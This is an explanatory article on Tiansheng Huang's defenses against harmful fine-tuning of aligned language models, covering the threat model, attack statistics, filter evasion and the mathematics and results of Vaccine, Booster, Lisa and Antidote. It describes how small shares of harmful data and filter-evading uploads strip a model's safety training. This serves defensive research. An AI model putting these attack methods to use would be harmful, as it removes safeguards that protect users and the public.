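# Tiansheng Huang's research on defending aligned language models against harmful fine-tuning

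## How fine-tuning services can undo safety training, and why Huang sees a threat

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens a language model's safety alignment, the earlier training that taught it to refuse harmful requests and answer safely. The problem arises mainly in fine-tuning-as-a-service, where a customer uploads example conversations and the provider trains its model on them, then hosts the customized model for the customer. A small share of harmful examples in the upload can make the model give answers that the provider had trained it not to give. Several research groups reported this in the autumn of 2023, and researchers then began looking for defenses.

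Tiansheng Huang has contributed four defenses, one attack and a regularly updated survey to that search as a PhD student of Ling Liu, who directs the Distributed Data Intensive Systems Lab at Georgia Tech. His homepage also lists earlier work on federated learning, in which many devices or organizations train a shared model without handing over their data. Georgia Tech's *CS Student Named Google Ph.D. Fellow* reports that he received a 2025 Google PhD Fellowship. In June 2026, his profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, still gave his affiliation as Georgia Tech, but *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a February paper he co-wrote, lists him at South China University of Technology, where he earned his earlier degrees.

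### From the provider's model to the customer's

The provider starts with a pre-trained model, which has learned to continue text from a very large corpus, and aligns it. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make the desired answer to a given prompt more probable. The optimizer does this by reducing the loss, which is high when the model assigns that answer a low probability. Many providers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer.

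Then a customer sends data, and the provider trains the aligned model again on it, usually by SFT. The optimizer lowers the loss on whatever the customer sent, and nothing in this second round of training refers to safety. To reduce computation, Huang's experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. In place of a large weight matrix W, the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are the thin matrices being trained.

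In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why providers usually do not repeat the safety training after fine-tuning. Alignment datasets are large, so a full repeat for every customer would cost too much, and further training could damage the skill that the customer paid for.

Most of Huang's defenses assume that the provider has some data of its own. An alignment dataset pairs harmful prompts with safe answers. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on another defense in the same setting, gives the example of a question about making a bomb and the reply "Sorry, I cannot help you". A harmful dataset pairs harmful prompts with harmful answers, and some defenses use it to simulate an attack. In his conference slides for *Booster*, Huang (2025) specifies that this second dataset comes from the same distribution as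 the attacker's data but contains different examples. This is a generous assumption, because it means the defender knows what kind of data the attacker will use.

The harmful ratio, p, is the share of the customer's data that is harmful. An upload of 1,000 examples with p = 0.1 contains 100 harmful examples and 900 harmless ones. Two measurements then describe the result:

- The harmful score is the percentage of the fine-tuned model's answers to unseen harmful prompts that a classifier marks unsafe. Lower is better.
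- Fine-tune accuracy is the model's accuracy on the customer's own task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Higher is better.

A defense has to do well on both. A model that refused every request would have a perfect harmful score and no customers.

### How little data it takes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a few malicious examples could break a model's safeguards, and that ordinary, harmless datasets could weaken them too. They did part of this work through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the result did not depend on access to a model's weights. *Shadow Alignment*, published the same month, reported that it took 100 malicious examples.

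More recent figures show the effect when only a small share of the fine-tuning data is harmful. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples with no added defense. The harmful score was 15.10% when all the data was harmless, 21.00% when 5% of it was harmful and 27.60% at 10%. The score fell to 25.80% at 15%, so differences of a point or two in such tables probably mean little.

The damage is also hard for a customer or provider to notice if they check only how well the model does its job. In the survey's main demonstration, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned it on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, with varying proportions of harmful data mixed in. The harmful score rose with the proportion of harmful data, while accuracy on the film reviews hardly changed.

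They also found that the model's loss on the original alignment data rose with p, a sign that it was forgetting its refusals. Training on harmful examples lowered the loss on those examples and on other harmful examples the model had not seen. A small dataset can therefore weaken a model's safety broadly, because a model that learns to answer some dangerous questions becomes more likely to answer others.

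Huang's results for harmless data differ from those of Qi and colleagues. In a footnote to *Vaccine*, the paper that introduced Huang's first defense, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) report that fine-tuning without any harmful examples did not effectively break alignment on any of the three datasets they tried, at any sample size. The settings explain much of the difference. Qi and colleagues included broad collections of instructions and helpful answers, which may teach a model to comply with whatever it is asked, while sentiment labels do not. Huang's training steps were also small. The survey, which reuses some of the *Vaccine* results, gives a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.00001 for customer data, a hundredth of the rate for alignment, and Huang and colleagues say they chose it partly because it does not raise the harmful score much. The footnote therefore shows that some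 harmless fine-tuning is safe under mild settings, but not that harmless data is safe in general. Huang and colleagues accept in the survey that such data can weaken alignment, though less than harmful data does.

### Careless customers and hostile ones

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do and how the defender can respond. In the survey's threat model, the customer controls only the uploaded data, not the training algorithm or settings such as the learning rate. The provider controls the alignment, fine-tuning and deployment, and may filter or alter the uploaded data. This threat model doesn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain outside the developer's control. An attacker who retrains an open-weight model also chooses the algorithm, and a defense that works inside a provider's service may be of no use.

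Huang and colleagues consider the more common case to be the careless customer, who gathers data from real use and does not or cannot check it. In his slides, Huang gives the example of someone who wants a chatbot that talks like a romantic partner and uploads a set of affectionate chats. In one of them, the partner advises keeping $100 that a stranger has dropped in the street, because the household needs groceries. The customer intends no attack, but the model now trains on a bad answer along with the good ones.

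In the survey, the hostile customer deliberately uploads harmful data to frame the provider, which is an unusual motive. The customer poisons the model, prompts it for something harmful, and then points out that the answer came from the provider's servers. According to the survey, the provider cannot deny liability, and regulators might shut the service down for good.

In support, the survey cites SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large models, as an example of regulation that might soon apply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, the same month the survey first appeared. The bill would have fitted the scenario poorly anyway, because it dealt with "critical harms" such as mass-casualty weapons or damage of at least $500 million, which are far more serious than a customer coaxing an offensive answer out of a private chatbot. SB 53, the narrower law that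 California adopted in September 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The argument holds only in a weaker form. A provider is in some sense answerable for a model it hosts, to regulators and the press if not always in court, and Liu and colleagues repeat the warning about legal liability in 2026, citing other works. But a customer who planted the harmful data would have a weak case against the provider, whose records would show who uploaded it. A careless customer seems to pose a more serious legal risk. If a shop fine-tunes a support chatbot on unchecked data and the chatbot gives a member of the public dangerous advice, the injured person had no part in the training, and both the shop and the provider would have to explain their role.

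### Why Huang does not rely on filtering

The obvious remedy is to screen uploaded data and delete anything harmful. According to the survey, OpenAI and Google responded to the first attacks by running uploads through guardrail models, which are classifiers that flag harmful text. This made attacks that used openly harmful data less effective. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (May 2026), also a survey, concludes that providers can detect explicitly harmful data if they combine screening with safeguards during training and tests afterwards. Huang evaluated all four of his defenses on SFT with LoRA, but fine-tuning services now offer other methods too. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model learns from grades on its own answers.

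Huang and colleagues object that filters make mistakes. They tested a moderation model from BeaverTails, a public collection of safe and unsafe answers, and found that it passed 7.71% of harmful examples as harmless and wrongly removed 3.64% of harmless ones. In the upload of 1,000 examples with 100 harmful ones, it would miss about 8 harmful examples and remove about 33 harmless ones.

Those numbers support the conclusion less firmly than the survey implies. After filtering, the harmful ratio in this example falls from 10% to a little under 1%, well below the smallest ratio that Liu and colleagues tested. For a careless customer with a modest dataset, an imperfect filter may be most of the defense the provider needs. Missed examples matter more in large uploads. With 100,000 examples and the same harmful ratio, some 770 harmful ones would pass, several times the number in *Shadow Alignment*,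 although they may not do the same damage when mixed with 90,000 harmless ones. The error rates also come from one research classifier, not from the filters that OpenAI and Google run.

Hostile customers are the stronger reason for doubt, because a filter with a low error rate on ordinary harmful text may still miss text written to evade it. In *Virus* (2025), Huang and his co-authors found that attackers can evade guardrail filters of this kind. He therefore designs his defenses on the assumption that some harmful data will reach the training run. *Surgery* goes further and treats harmful and harmless examples as inseparable. This is convenient for testing a defense on its own, but it understates what a filter can do, and a real provider would use both a filter and a defense.

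Huang's harmful scores also come from a BeaverTails moderation model, so the same classifier errors affect them. A score of a few percent may be partly due to the classifier's mistakes.

### The "delicate veil" and where a defense can act

According to the survey, alignment gives way so easily because of pre-training: "Pre-trained LLMs are inherently shaped by every piece of filthy data they consume." On this view, alignment only covers what the model absorbed from that data with a "delicate veil," which harmful fine-tuning pulls aside.

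Huang and colleagues mostly assert this rather than prove it, though some evidence supports it. If a few harmful examples make a model answer many unrelated harmful questions, the examples are unlikely to have supplied all the knowledge in those answers. The survey also describes *Deep Ignorance* (2025), whose experiments showed that removing harmful material from the pre-training corpus reduces the effect of later harmful fine-tuning.

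In the *Vaccine* experiments, when the customer's data contained harmful examples, Huang and colleagues found harmful scores more than 30% lower in the aligned model than in one without safety training, so safety training gave some protection. When the data was entirely harmless, the model without safety training had the lower score, a result they call counter-intuitive. One possible reason is that a model trained on film-review labels gives useless replies to dangerous questions, which a classifier counts as safe. Whatever the cause, a pre-trained model does not necessarily give harmful answers just because it lacks safety training.

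If the problem originates in the pre-training corpus, the thorough fix is to clean the corpus, and recent versions of the survey list pre-training as a place to intervene. Huang's own defenses start later, with a model that has already been pre-trained, and they act at three stages. Vaccine and Booster are alignment-stage defenses. They change the safety training before any customer's data arrives, so the provider runs them only once, however many customers follow. Lisa is a fine-tuning-stage defense, which changes the training on the customer's data and adds computation to every job. Antidote is a post-fine-tuning-stage defense, which repairs the customized model afterwards. It also runs once per customer, but by then the provider can examine what the training has done.

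## Vaccine and Booster: making a model resistant before customers train it

With Vaccine or Booster, each customer's job is still ordinary SFT. Huang favors the alignment stage mainly because the provider runs the defense only once. How much this saves depends on which per-job defense it replaces. In Huang's tests, his fine-tuning-stage defense Lisa added about 5 GB of memory per job but no measurable time.

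A defense applied before customers train the model must also work without their data. Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, and researchers had already found ways to prepare them for this. Huang and colleagues object that those methods need the later training data in advance, which a provider does not have. Vaccine needs only an alignment dataset, while Booster also needs a harmful one.

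### Embedding drift

Each layer of a language model turns its input into lists of numbers, called hidden embeddings, and passes them to the next layer. Huang and colleagues ran the alignment data through a model before and after a customer's fine-tuning and measured the distance between the two sets of embeddings, which they call embedding drift. In a model aligned with SFT, this drift grew as the share of harmful examples in the customer's data rose.

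A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, so the output changes from Wx to Wx + ΔWx. The extra term ΔWx is the drift. If the drift is large, the embedding of a dangerous question may no longer carry the information that used to lead to a refusal.

During fine-tuning, the drift began to rise at about step 1,000 and the loss on the alignment data at about step 1,500. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that drift causes the forgetting. The order is consistent with that view, but both quantities come from the same changes in the weights, and a model with no safety training drifted too, though less. They call the idea a conjecture in their analysis, which is a safer description than "the fundamental reason" in their introduction.

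### How Vaccine trains the model

Vaccine adds artificial drift during alignment, so that the model learns to refuse in spite of it. The training problem is

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of L(w, ε)

w is the model's weights, and ε is a set of shifts, one for each layer's embedding. L is the average loss on the alignment data with those shifts in place, and ρ limits their total size. The inner maximization finds the shifts that most damage the safe answers, as a stand-in for harmful fine-tuning. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss low despite those shifts.

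Solving the inner problem exactly would take too long, so Huang and colleagues treat the loss as a straight-line function of the shifts. The most damaging shifts then point along the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For layer l, the formula is

ε_l = ρ × ∇_l L / ‖∇L‖

where ∇_l L is the gradient for that layer's embedding and ‖∇L‖ is the norm, or overall length, of all the layers' gradients taken together.

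Suppose a model has two layers whose embeddings are single numbers, with gradients 3 and 4. Suppose also that ρ = 2, as in the example run for the code from Huang's lab, the disl group. The joint norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the shifts are 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and 2 × 4/5 = 1.6. The estimated rise in the loss is 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. Shifting only the second layer, by the full 2, would give an estimated rise of 4 × 2 = 8.

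Every training step therefore takes two passes through the model. The first computes the gradients and uses them to calculate the shifts. The second runs the same batch of alignment data with the shifts added, and the optimizer uses the resulting gradients to update the weights. The finished model runs without any shifts.

The direction of the shifts matters. When Huang and colleagues replaced the computed shifts with random noise, one setting gave a harmful score of 56.0% and a fine-tune accuracy of 73.8%, compared with 49.0% and 93.6% for Vaccine with ρ = 2.

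### Vaccine's measured effect

For the main test, Huang and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B on 2,000 safe answers from BeaverTails and fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from SST2, the film-review task. At p = 0.1, Vaccine's harmful score was 48.2%, 7.0 percentage points below SFT's 55.2%. At p = 0.2, it was 56.6%, 3.4 points below SFT's 60.0%. Vaccine's accuracy on the reviews stayed within two points of SFT's at every harmful ratio.

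These gains are modest, and the scores are high for a defended model, because the Vaccine model already scored 43.8% before any customer fine-tuning. Fine-tuning at p = 0.1 added only 4.4 points, so most of the 48.2% comes from weak initial safety training, which Vaccine did not repair.

Chance also affects the scores. With 500 test prompts, each score has a sampling error of about two points, and SFT scored 59.2% in a separate test of a faster version of Vaccine. The 3.4-point difference at p = 0.2 could be mostly noise. The benefit is credible because Vaccine beat SFT at all five harmful ratios, on three models and on four tasks.

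Stronger protection can reduce accuracy. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method, penalizes changes to weights that mattered in earlier training. Its harmful score stayed at 50.6% whatever the harmful ratio, but its accuracy on the reviews fell to 80.6% at p = 0.2, compared with 95.0% for Vaccine.

The extra pass roughly doubles alignment time, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step. The faster version computes the shifts only once every 100 steps. It scored 51.0%, against 50.4% for full Vaccine, and took 2% longer than SFT. Even with shifts once every 10,000 steps, the score was 53.2%, 6.0 points below SFT. Alignment takes 20,000 steps at the default settings, so training would have applied the shifts only about twice. Two steps are unlikely to produce that much resistance, so some of the difference is probably chance.

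### Harmful perturbation and the Booster objective

Vaccine trains only on safe answers. Huang and four co-authors doubted that this was enough, so in Booster, published at the ICLR conference in 2025, they explored using harmful data during alignment as well.

Booster defines a harmful perturbation as the change in a model's weights when the optimizer takes one fine-tuning step on harmful data, which lowers the loss on that data. To see its effect, Huang and his coauthors fine-tuned an aligned Llama2-7B separately on harmful data and on SST2, a dataset of film reviews. The harmful data raised the harmful score as the loss on harmful answers fell. The film reviews barely changed the score and slightly raised that loss.

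Booster concludes that harmful perturbation, the change to a model's weights from a training step on harmful data, breaks alignment. This explanation comes close to restating the problem, since any training step is meant to lower the loss on its own data. The idea is more useful as a guide to defense, because the defender can try to control how fast the harmful loss falls. In his conference slides, Huang uses the label "fantasy curve" for the ideal result, a model that learns nothing harmful however many steps it trains on harmful data.

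Booster approaches that curve by minimizing

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

The first term, f(w), is the loss on the alignment dataset, and h(w) is the loss on the harmful dataset. The expression inside the last h is the model after one simulated harmful step of length α. The bracket is how much that step lowers the harmful loss, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes that reduction.

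In a model with one weight, harmful loss h(w) = w²/2 and step size α = 0.1, the gradient at w = 3 is 3. Dividing it by its size gives 1, so the simulated step moves w to 2.9 and lowers the harmful loss from 4.5 to 4.205, a drop of 0.295. At w = 2, the same step would lower it by only 0.195. The regularizer, the second part of the objective, therefore pushes w down toward 2 and beyond, where a harmful step lowers the loss less. For small steps, the drop is roughly α times the steepness of the harmful loss, so Booster in effect steers the model toward weights where that loss is flat.

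Computing the exact update is expensive. The direction of the simulated step itself changes with w, and accounting for this requires second derivatives of h. Huang drops that second-order term by treating it as 1. In the one-weight example this costs nothing, because the normalized gradient is 1 for every positive w, but in a large model it is an approximation. The update becomes

w ← w − η [∇f(w) + λ(∇h(w) − ∇h(w′))]

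where η is the learning rate and w′ is the model after the simulated step. Each of the three gradients needs its own pass: one on alignment data, one on harmful data, and one on the same harmful data after the step.

### How Booster differs from TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues released TAR in August 2024, a month before Booster. It was designed for open-weight models and, like Booster, simulates an attack during training. In Huang's simplified form, TAR maximizes the harmful loss after the simulated steps, so that the attacked model is still bad at giving harmful answers. Booster minimizes how much the simulated attack lowers the harmful loss, without setting a target for the loss itself. TAR also trains on ordinary data to keep the model useful, whereas Booster trains on safe answers to harmful prompts.

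In the one-weight example, Booster moves w toward zero, where the curve is flat, while TAR moves it away from zero, where the harmful loss is higher. Nothing in TAR's term limits how far w goes. Huang ran into this problem when he tried a similar term. The harmful loss exploded, and the model ended up repeating a single word.

Oddly, alignment with Booster raised the harmful loss only from 1.582 to 1.736, while alignment with SFT raised it to 3.920. A Booster model therefore starts the customer's fine-tuning with a much lower harmful loss than an SFT model, but its loss then falls more slowly and ends up higher. Huang suggests that the regularizer changes how safety training carries over to harmful answers. There may be a simpler explanation, because in the one-weight example the flat part of the curve is also where the harmful loss is low.

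### Booster's results and weak points

Huang tested Booster on Llama2-7B with SST2, as in the *Vaccine* experiments, but with a different alignment setup. The harmful scores below are for p = 0.1 and different numbers of fine-tuning examples.

| Method | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.6% | 33.7% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Vaccine | 4.5% | 28.3% | 53.6% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
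| Booster | 3.8% | 8.3% | 20.1% | 33.6% | 50.9% |

With 1,000 examples, Booster's score was 20.0 points below Vaccine's and 25.4 below SFT's, with no loss of accuracy on the reviews. On Gemma2-9B, a newer model from Google, it cut the score from 64.3% to 11.2%. When all the customer's data was harmless, Booster was also more accurate than SFT, at 92.9% against 81.5%. Huang guesses that the SFT model had learned to refuse too readily.

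The protection weakens as the customer uploads more examples. With 2,500 examples, 250 of them harmful, about half the model's answers were unsafe, and a hostile customer can easily upload that many. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) call defenses of this general kind fragile because a model can still learn harmful material in a few fine-tuning steps.

The customer's task matters as much. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with helpful answers, Booster scored 36.7%, close to SFT's 40.7%, while Lisa scored 14.3%. AlpacaEval is closer than SST2's film reviews to what a customer building a chatbot would want. Huang also trained for 100 rounds on AlpacaEval and only 20 on SST2, which gave the harmful examples more time to affect the model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Booster's lead over Vaccine almost disappeared, with scores of 9.5% and 10.5% at p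 = 0.1, though Booster solved more of the problems (18.1% against 13.6%).

Poor settings can make Booster worse than no defense. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the harmful score from 8.3% to 72.4%, and raising λ from the default of 5 to 100 gave a score of 77.2%. Huang acknowledges that the best values differ between tasks, but the provider has to choose one set before it knows what customers will want. The provider would catch failures this large by first trying the aligned model on a few sample tasks.

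Booster also fails when the provider has too few harmful examples. The score was 54.0% with 20 examples and higher with fewer, but it fell to 5.1% with 50. A provider can easily find 50 examples, but it may be harder to find ones that resemble a future attack as closely as Huang's did.

Alignment took 1.86 hours with Booster and 0.54 hours with SFT, and Booster needed 8.5 GB more memory. The additional 1.32 hours is about as long as 13 of the customer fine-tuning jobs in the same test, so a provider with many customers would hardly notice the extra time.

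### Why scores from the two papers do not compare

SFT scored 55.2% in the *Vaccine* experiments and 33.7% in the Booster experiments, although both used the same model, task, number of fine-tuning examples and harmful ratio. The difference comes from the safety training. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which Huang co-authored, tested a modified version of Vaccine called T-Vaccine, and its results help to explain the difference. The LoRA rank in the table is the width of the small added matrices.

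| | Vaccine paper | Booster paper | T-Vaccine paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers used | 2,000, BeaverTails | 5,000, enriched BeaverTails | 2,000, enriched BeaverTails |
| LoRA rank | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| Rounds of alignment | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| SFT score, p = 0 | 48.60% | 1.30% | 1.00% |
| SFT score, p = 0.1 | 55.20% | 33.70% | 30.94% |
| Vaccine score, p = 0.1 | 48.20% | 28.30% | 23.75% |

The gap appeared even when the fine-tuning data was harmless. The SFT model gave unsafe answers to almost half the test prompts in the first paper and to about one in 75 in the second. Liu and colleagues kept the rank, learning rate and number of safe answers from the first paper but took the answers from the enriched dataset, which Rosati and colleagues had built from BeaverTails. The resulting SFT scores are close to those in the Booster paper, so the enriched data probably explains most of the gap.

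The amount of alignment data matters too. When Huang aligned with 500 safe answers instead of 5,000, Booster's score at p = 0.1 rose from 8.3% to 26.6%, and Vaccine's from 28.3% to 60.2%.

Differences within a paper are more reliable than comparisons of scores across papers. Vaccine's advantage over SFT at p = 0.1 was 7.0, 5.4 and 7.2 points in the three papers, which is fairly consistent given how much the scores vary. Comparing scores across the papers would make plain SFT, at 33.7%, look more protective than Vaccine, at 48.2%.

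### Two successors

T-Vaccine trains and shifts only a few layers at each step, favoring those where harmful data produces the largest gradients. At p = 0.1, it lowered the harmful score from Vaccine's 23.75% to 14.97%. It also cut memory use from 34.25 GB to 23.45 GB, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. In *CTRAP* (2025), Yi, Huang and colleagues instead prepare the model during alignment so that persistent harmful fine-tuning destroys its general command of language, making it useless to the attacker.

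## Lisa and Antidote: defenses during and after fine-tuning

Vaccine and Booster prepare a model before the provider has seen the customer's data. Once the data arrives, the provider can take a more direct approach and mix some of its own alignment data into the customer's upload. The model then keeps training on refusals while it learns the customer's task. Zong and colleagues introduced this method as VLGuard for models that process images, and it carries over easily to text.

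In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) object that data mixing takes considerable extra computation, because the provider must repeat it for every customer. The same is true of Lisa. In their timings, 1,000 training steps took about 116 seconds with SFT, 122 with data mixing and 125 with Lisa. Lisa's lower harmful score is a better argument for using it. When they fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 5,000 examples from the SST2 film reviews, a tenth of them harmful, the harmful score was 51.6% with SFT, 43.9% with data mixing and 40.2% with Lisa, with almost the same accuracy on the reviews.

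### Bi-State Optimization

Lisa, short for lazy safety alignment, grew out of a simpler method that Huang and colleagues call Bi-State Optimization (BSO). Its aim is to minimize

f(w) + g(w)

where f is the loss on the alignment dataset, as in Booster, and g is the loss on the customer's data. BSO trains the model on alignment data for K₁ steps, switches to the customer's data for K₂ steps, and repeats the cycle until training ends.

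With 500 alignment steps and 500 customer steps, BSO lowered the harmful score from 51.6% to 46.0%. But alignment steps use computation without teaching the model anything about the customer's task, so a provider would want as few as possible. With 100 alignment steps and 900 customer steps, the score was 48.4%, which is worse than with data mixing.

Huang and colleagues found that the loss on the alignment data rose during these lopsided runs. The combined gradient of the two losses also did not settle near zero, which it should do when training approaches a minimum. The weights moved a long way between one switch and the next, which the researchers call excess drift. This drift is a distance between weights, unlike the embedding drift in the Vaccine experiments. The researchers conjecture that a long run on customer data moves the model to a point that suits only that data.

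### The proximal term

Lisa adds a penalty for moving away from the last switching point, known as a proximal term. The two halves of each cycle become

- alignment state: minimize f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w_t‖²
- customer state: minimize g(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃‖²

Here w_t is the model at the end of the previous customer state, w̃ is the model at the end of the alignment state just before, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

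For example, suppose a model has a single weight w that starts at 0, and the customer loss is (w − 1)²/2. Ordinary training would move the weight to 1, where the loss is zero. With ρ = 1, the penalty is w²/2, and the sum of the two is lowest at w = 0.5. The customer loss therefore falls from 0.5 to only 0.125, so the model learns only part of the task.

The benefit appears over several cycles. Suppose the alignment loss is w²/2, which is lowest at 0, and each state runs until it reaches its exact minimum. Under BSO, the weight then jumps between 0 and 1 forever, and the customer gets the model at 1, as if the alignment steps had never happened. With the penalty, the weight goes from 0.5 back to 0.25, then up to 0.625, and eventually swings between 1/3 and 2/3. A stronger penalty gives a better balance but slows learning. With ρ = 10, the weight would eventually swing between about 0.48 and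 0.52, close to the best compromise of 0.5, but the first customer state would move it only to 0.09.

Huang and colleagues prove that Lisa converges, under some standard assumptions, if ρ is greater than L, a limit on how quickly the gradients of the two losses can change. They describe a large ρ as necessary, but the proof shows only that it is sufficient. The theorem also establishes little about safety, and it is weaker evidence for the penalty than the experiments are. It shows that the sum of f's gradient at the end of one state and g's gradient at the end of the other goes to zero. In the example, BSO's endpoints of 0 and 1 already meet that condition, because each loss is flat at its own minimum.

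These are the results on the film reviews for different divisions of 1,000 steps, with p = 0.1 and ρ = 1:

| Alignment / customer steps | BSO harmful score | Lisa harmful score | Lisa accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 37.3% | 35.3% | 94.6% |
| 500 / 500 | 46.0% | 37.9% | 94.4% |
| 100 / 900 | 48.4% | 40.9% | 95.1% |
| 0 / 1,000 | 51.6% | 32.0% | 86.0% |

The division of steps matters much less with the penalty than without it. In the last row, which uses no alignment data, BSO is just SFT, while the penalty alone gives Lisa its lowest harmful score but lowers its accuracy by about nine points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model staying close to its aligned starting point. Much of Lisa's protection seems to come from limiting how far the model moves, and the alignment steps let the model learn the task without losing all of that protection.

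### What Lisa achieves and what it costs

Lisa protects better than Vaccine when the upload is very harmful. When every customer example was harmful, Lisa scored 44.1%, compared with 52.6% for SFT and 53.4% for Vaccine. The two defenses also work well together. At p = 0.1, a model aligned with Vaccine and fine-tuned with Lisa scored 32.3%, about eight points below Lisa alone.

Lisa compares less favorably with a filter. Huang and colleagues screened the uploaded data with the BeaverTails moderation model and then used plain SFT. At p = 0.1, the harmful score was 35.0% with the filter, 37.3% with Lisa, and 34.2% with both. Averaged over uploads from 10% to 100% harmful, the filter and Lisa were about equal (39.1% and 39.9%), and the combination was clearly better (34.2%). The filter had some advantage in this test because the same moderation model also graded the answers. Even so, the results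 suggest that a provider should start with a filter and add Lisa to deal with the harmful data it misses.

In the Booster experiments, where the initial safety training was stronger, Lisa scored 23.7% on the film reviews, 10 points below SFT but about 15 above Booster. Booster's lead disappeared as the upload grew, and with 2,500 examples both scored about 51%. Lisa's large lead on AlpacaEval is probably due to the longer training there, because Booster's protection has to last through all 100 rounds, while Lisa returns to the alignment data in every cycle.

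Lisa can also make the model learn the new task less well, as in the one-weight example. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Lisa's accuracy in the Booster experiments was 12.0%, compared with 15.2% for SFT. In Lisa's own paper, the figures with Llama2-7B were 17.9% for Lisa and 22.1% for SFT, although with Mistral-7B, another open model, Lisa did better than SFT (28.0% against 24.3%). Accuracy on film reviews hardly drops, probably because a model needs to change very little to label a sentence positive or negative.

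Lisa also adds overhead for every customer. It keeps a copy of the last switching point in memory, and the size of that copy depends on how many weights the provider trains, not on how much data the customer sends. In three separate sets of experiments, the extra memory was 3.1 GB with LoRA matrices of rank 8, 5.3 GB with rank 32 and 19.9 GB with rank 256. Huang and colleagues are mainly concerned about the computation repeated for each customer, though they expect a good alignment-stage defense to be technically harder. They tested Lisa only on models aligned with SFT, not with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

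### Antidote: removing weights after training

*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, August 2024; published at ICML 2025) reports that defenses applied during alignment or fine-tuning fail when the provider fine-tunes with a high learning rate or for many epochs (full passes through the customer's data). Providers can't always avoid those settings, because some tasks need them. Antidote leaves both alignment and fine-tuning as ordinary SFT and repairs the model afterwards, so in principle the repair doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

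The repair borrows a scoring rule called Wanda from research on compressing models. The provider runs a harmful dataset through the fine-tuned model and gives each weight the score

score_j = average of |w_j| × ‖X_j‖

where w_j is the weight and ‖X_j‖ is the size of the input that it multiplies, averaged over the harmful examples. A weight scores highly if it is large, or if harmful text sends a strong signal through it. Antidote then sets the top-scoring share of weights, α, to zero and leaves the rest alone.

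Suppose three weights are 0.5, −2 and 1, and their inputs have sizes 4, 0.5 and 1.5. The scores are 2, 1 and 1.5. If α is one third, Antidote deletes the first weight, which has the highest score despite being the smallest in magnitude. Compression instead deletes the lowest-scoring weights, because the model should still work without them.

The repair involves no further training, so it takes little compute. It took 0.04 hours (about two and a half minutes) after a 0.78-hour fine-tuning job, and needed less memory than the job itself.

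### Learning rates and the pruning share

Huang and colleagues tested different learning rates on GSM8K, using 5,000 customer examples, 20% of them harmful. Each cell shows the harmful score followed by the accuracy, both in percent.

| Learning rate | SFT | Vaccine | Lisa | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 52.8 / 4.3 | 46.5 / 1.8 | 52.3 / 4.0 | 53.5 / 4.1 |
| 0.000001 | 70.3 / 14.0 | 66.0 / 10.9 | 55.0 / 5.7 | 61.8 / 11.2 |
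| 0.00001 | 80.1 / 23.1 | 79.4 / 25.5 | 64.4 / 13.6 | 65.6 / 17.5 |
| 0.0001 | 77.8 / 21.9 | 80.6 / 24.2 | 73.2 / 21.9 | 65.3 / 16.1 |
| 0.001 | 79.8 / 23.3 | 77.5 / 25.8 | 77.3 / 24.7 | 68.8 / 20.4 |

The problem is clearest with Lisa. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the one used in Huang's earlier papers, Lisa cut the harmful score by almost 16 points but solved far fewer problems than SFT. Raising the rate to 0.0001 brought its accuracy level with SFT's but removed most of the protection. Antidote's harmful score stayed between 61% and 69% at every rate high enough for the model to learn anything. Lisa's protection also weakened with more epochs. Between 5 and 40 epochs, its harmful score rose from 54.8% to 75.0%, while Antidote's fell from 66.8% to 63.6%.

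The results for Vaccine fit the explanation less well. It gave no real protection even at a learning rate of 0.00001, where it had helped in earlier tests. This upload contained 1,000 harmful examples, ten times as many as in the main Vaccine test, which may matter more than the learning rate. SFT gained nothing from rates above 0.00001 on this task, so the need for a higher rate came from Lisa rather than the task.

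Lisa's penalty seems to need retuning when the setup changes. With 1,000 film-review examples and a penalty of ρ = 1, Lisa's accuracy was 91.3% in its own paper but 33.7% in the Antidote experiments, which used a higher learning rate and larger LoRA matrices.

Antidote also reduces accuracy. At learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.0001, it solved about a quarter fewer problems than the SFT model. The text of the 2024 preprint puts the average loss across learning rates at 0.38 points, but the scores in its table give 3.5.

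The provider can trade safety against accuracy by changing α. On the film reviews, SFT had a harmful score of 79.4% and an accuracy of 95.2%. Pruning 1% of the weights lowered the harmful score to 73.6% with almost no loss of accuracy. Pruning 10% lowered it to 64.6% with an accuracy of 93.4%, and pruning 15% lowered it to 58.9% with an accuracy of 91.1%. Pruning 25% lowered the harmful score by only two more points and reduced accuracy to 80.1%.

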